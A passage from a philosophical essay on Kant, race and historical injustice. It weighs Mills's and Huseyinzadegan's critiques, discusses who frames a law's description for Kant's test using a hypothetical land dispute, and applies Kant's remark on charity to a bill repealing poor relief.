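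Her standard gives a legislator more guidance than equal respect does, but it is not a historical principle in Nozick's sense. It would give a freed slave land because a worker needs independence, and for the same reason it would give land to a poor white farmhand whose family had never been enslaved. It does not measure what slaveholders owed for generations of unpaid work. Land could also be a compromised form of repair, because a legislator could have compensated one group with what the country had taken from another. Basevich notes that the government's programme of giving western farms to settlers depended on taking land from indigenous peoples.

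### Whether Kantianism can be repaired

Dilek Huseyinzadegan accepts Mills's account of the past but has come to doubt his remedy. In *Charles Mills' 'Black Radical Kantianism' as a Plot Twist for Kant Studies* (2022), she praises him for refusing to separate Kant's principles from Kant's writings on race, history and geography. She argues that those writings determine where Kant's ideals apply and to whom. They describe progress as led by Europe and rank human beings by race and sex. In 2019 she still hoped that readers who faced this honestly could build a better Kantian politics. By 2022 she thought that Kant's ideals could not be separated from the rest of his system.

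Other readers are more hopeful. *Reinventing Kant?* (2022) argues that philosophers can keep using Kant's universalism if they also recognise his racism. Pauline Kleingeld has argued that Kant gave up his racial hierarchy in the 1790s. Mills left open whether he did, and pointed out that even if so, Kant would still have held racist views for most of his career.

Huseyinzadegan's argument is strong evidence that Kant did not always mean his principles to cover everyone equally, but it is a weaker reason to give those principles up. Kant's argument against a hereditary nobility also condemns a racial hierarchy, whether or not he saw this, and it does not depend on Europe leading the world. Still, she is right to see a danger in keeping only the attractive parts of Kant. Someone who treats his exclusions as unfortunate slips may never ask what similar exclusions did to the people who lived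 under them.

### Who decides the description

Hegel complained that Kant's test takes property for granted. A legislator who describes the land law without mentioning that the land was seized also assumes that the present owners are the rightful ones, so the test's verdict depends on who writes the description.

Kant gives this job to the legislator, and his voting rules could exclude the people most likely to object. If 10 hectares cannot support the Brooks, their sons may have to work on the Ashbys' estate. The sons would then no longer be their own masters, so they would lose their votes. The Ashbys would keep their votes and have good reason to describe the law without mentioning the seizure.

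Giving everyone the vote would help, but Mills shows that a wrong can disappear from public knowledge in other ways. Slave societies in America generally did not let black witnesses testify against white people. In German South West Africa, settlers demanded that it take seven African witnesses to outweigh one white witness. After the 1921 race riot in Tulsa, Oklahoma, which may have killed 300 people, black residents kept the memory alive among themselves. When Ed Wheeler, a white researcher, looked for evidence in 1970, the official records had vanished. Survivors showed him their photographs only after he promised them anonymity.

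People can also leave out the past without meaning to. Mills cites the sociologist Thomas Shapiro, who interviewed white Americans about their finances. One woman listed the sums she and her husband had received from their parents, then described the couple as self-made. If asked whether her society's rules were fair, she would presumably have given a sincere but misleading answer.

A sensible safeguard is to let anyone who must obey a law add a fact to its description, and then to apply the test again. Others may dispute the fact or argue that it should make no difference, so an alleged victim's account is not final. The Ashbys might prove that the Brooks' grandfather had stolen the same 40 hectares from them, which would change the verdict. Or they might prove that they had since sold half of the land to people who knew nothing of the seizure, in which case the state might owe the Brooks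 money instead of that half. The safeguard does not determine how far back to look, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about that.

### The bill to end poor relief

Supporters of the repeal say that taxpayers' money belongs to those who earned it and that private charity can replace the relief. Kant gives a reason to doubt both claims in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second half of *The Metaphysics of Morals*. In a passage that Marey quotes, he writes that rich people are generally rich because "they are favoured by the injustice of the government", which makes others dependent on their charity. He then asks whether a rich man's help in such circumstances deserves to be called charity.

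If Kant's remark is true of the country in question, the repeal would make some people beg for what they are owed, so this step counts against the repeal. If the country's wealth and poverty have mostly innocent causes, the objection largely disappears. Even where the objection holds, poor relief is a crude way to repair past wrongs, because it also goes to destitute people whom nobody robbed and gives nothing to victims who have stayed out of poverty.
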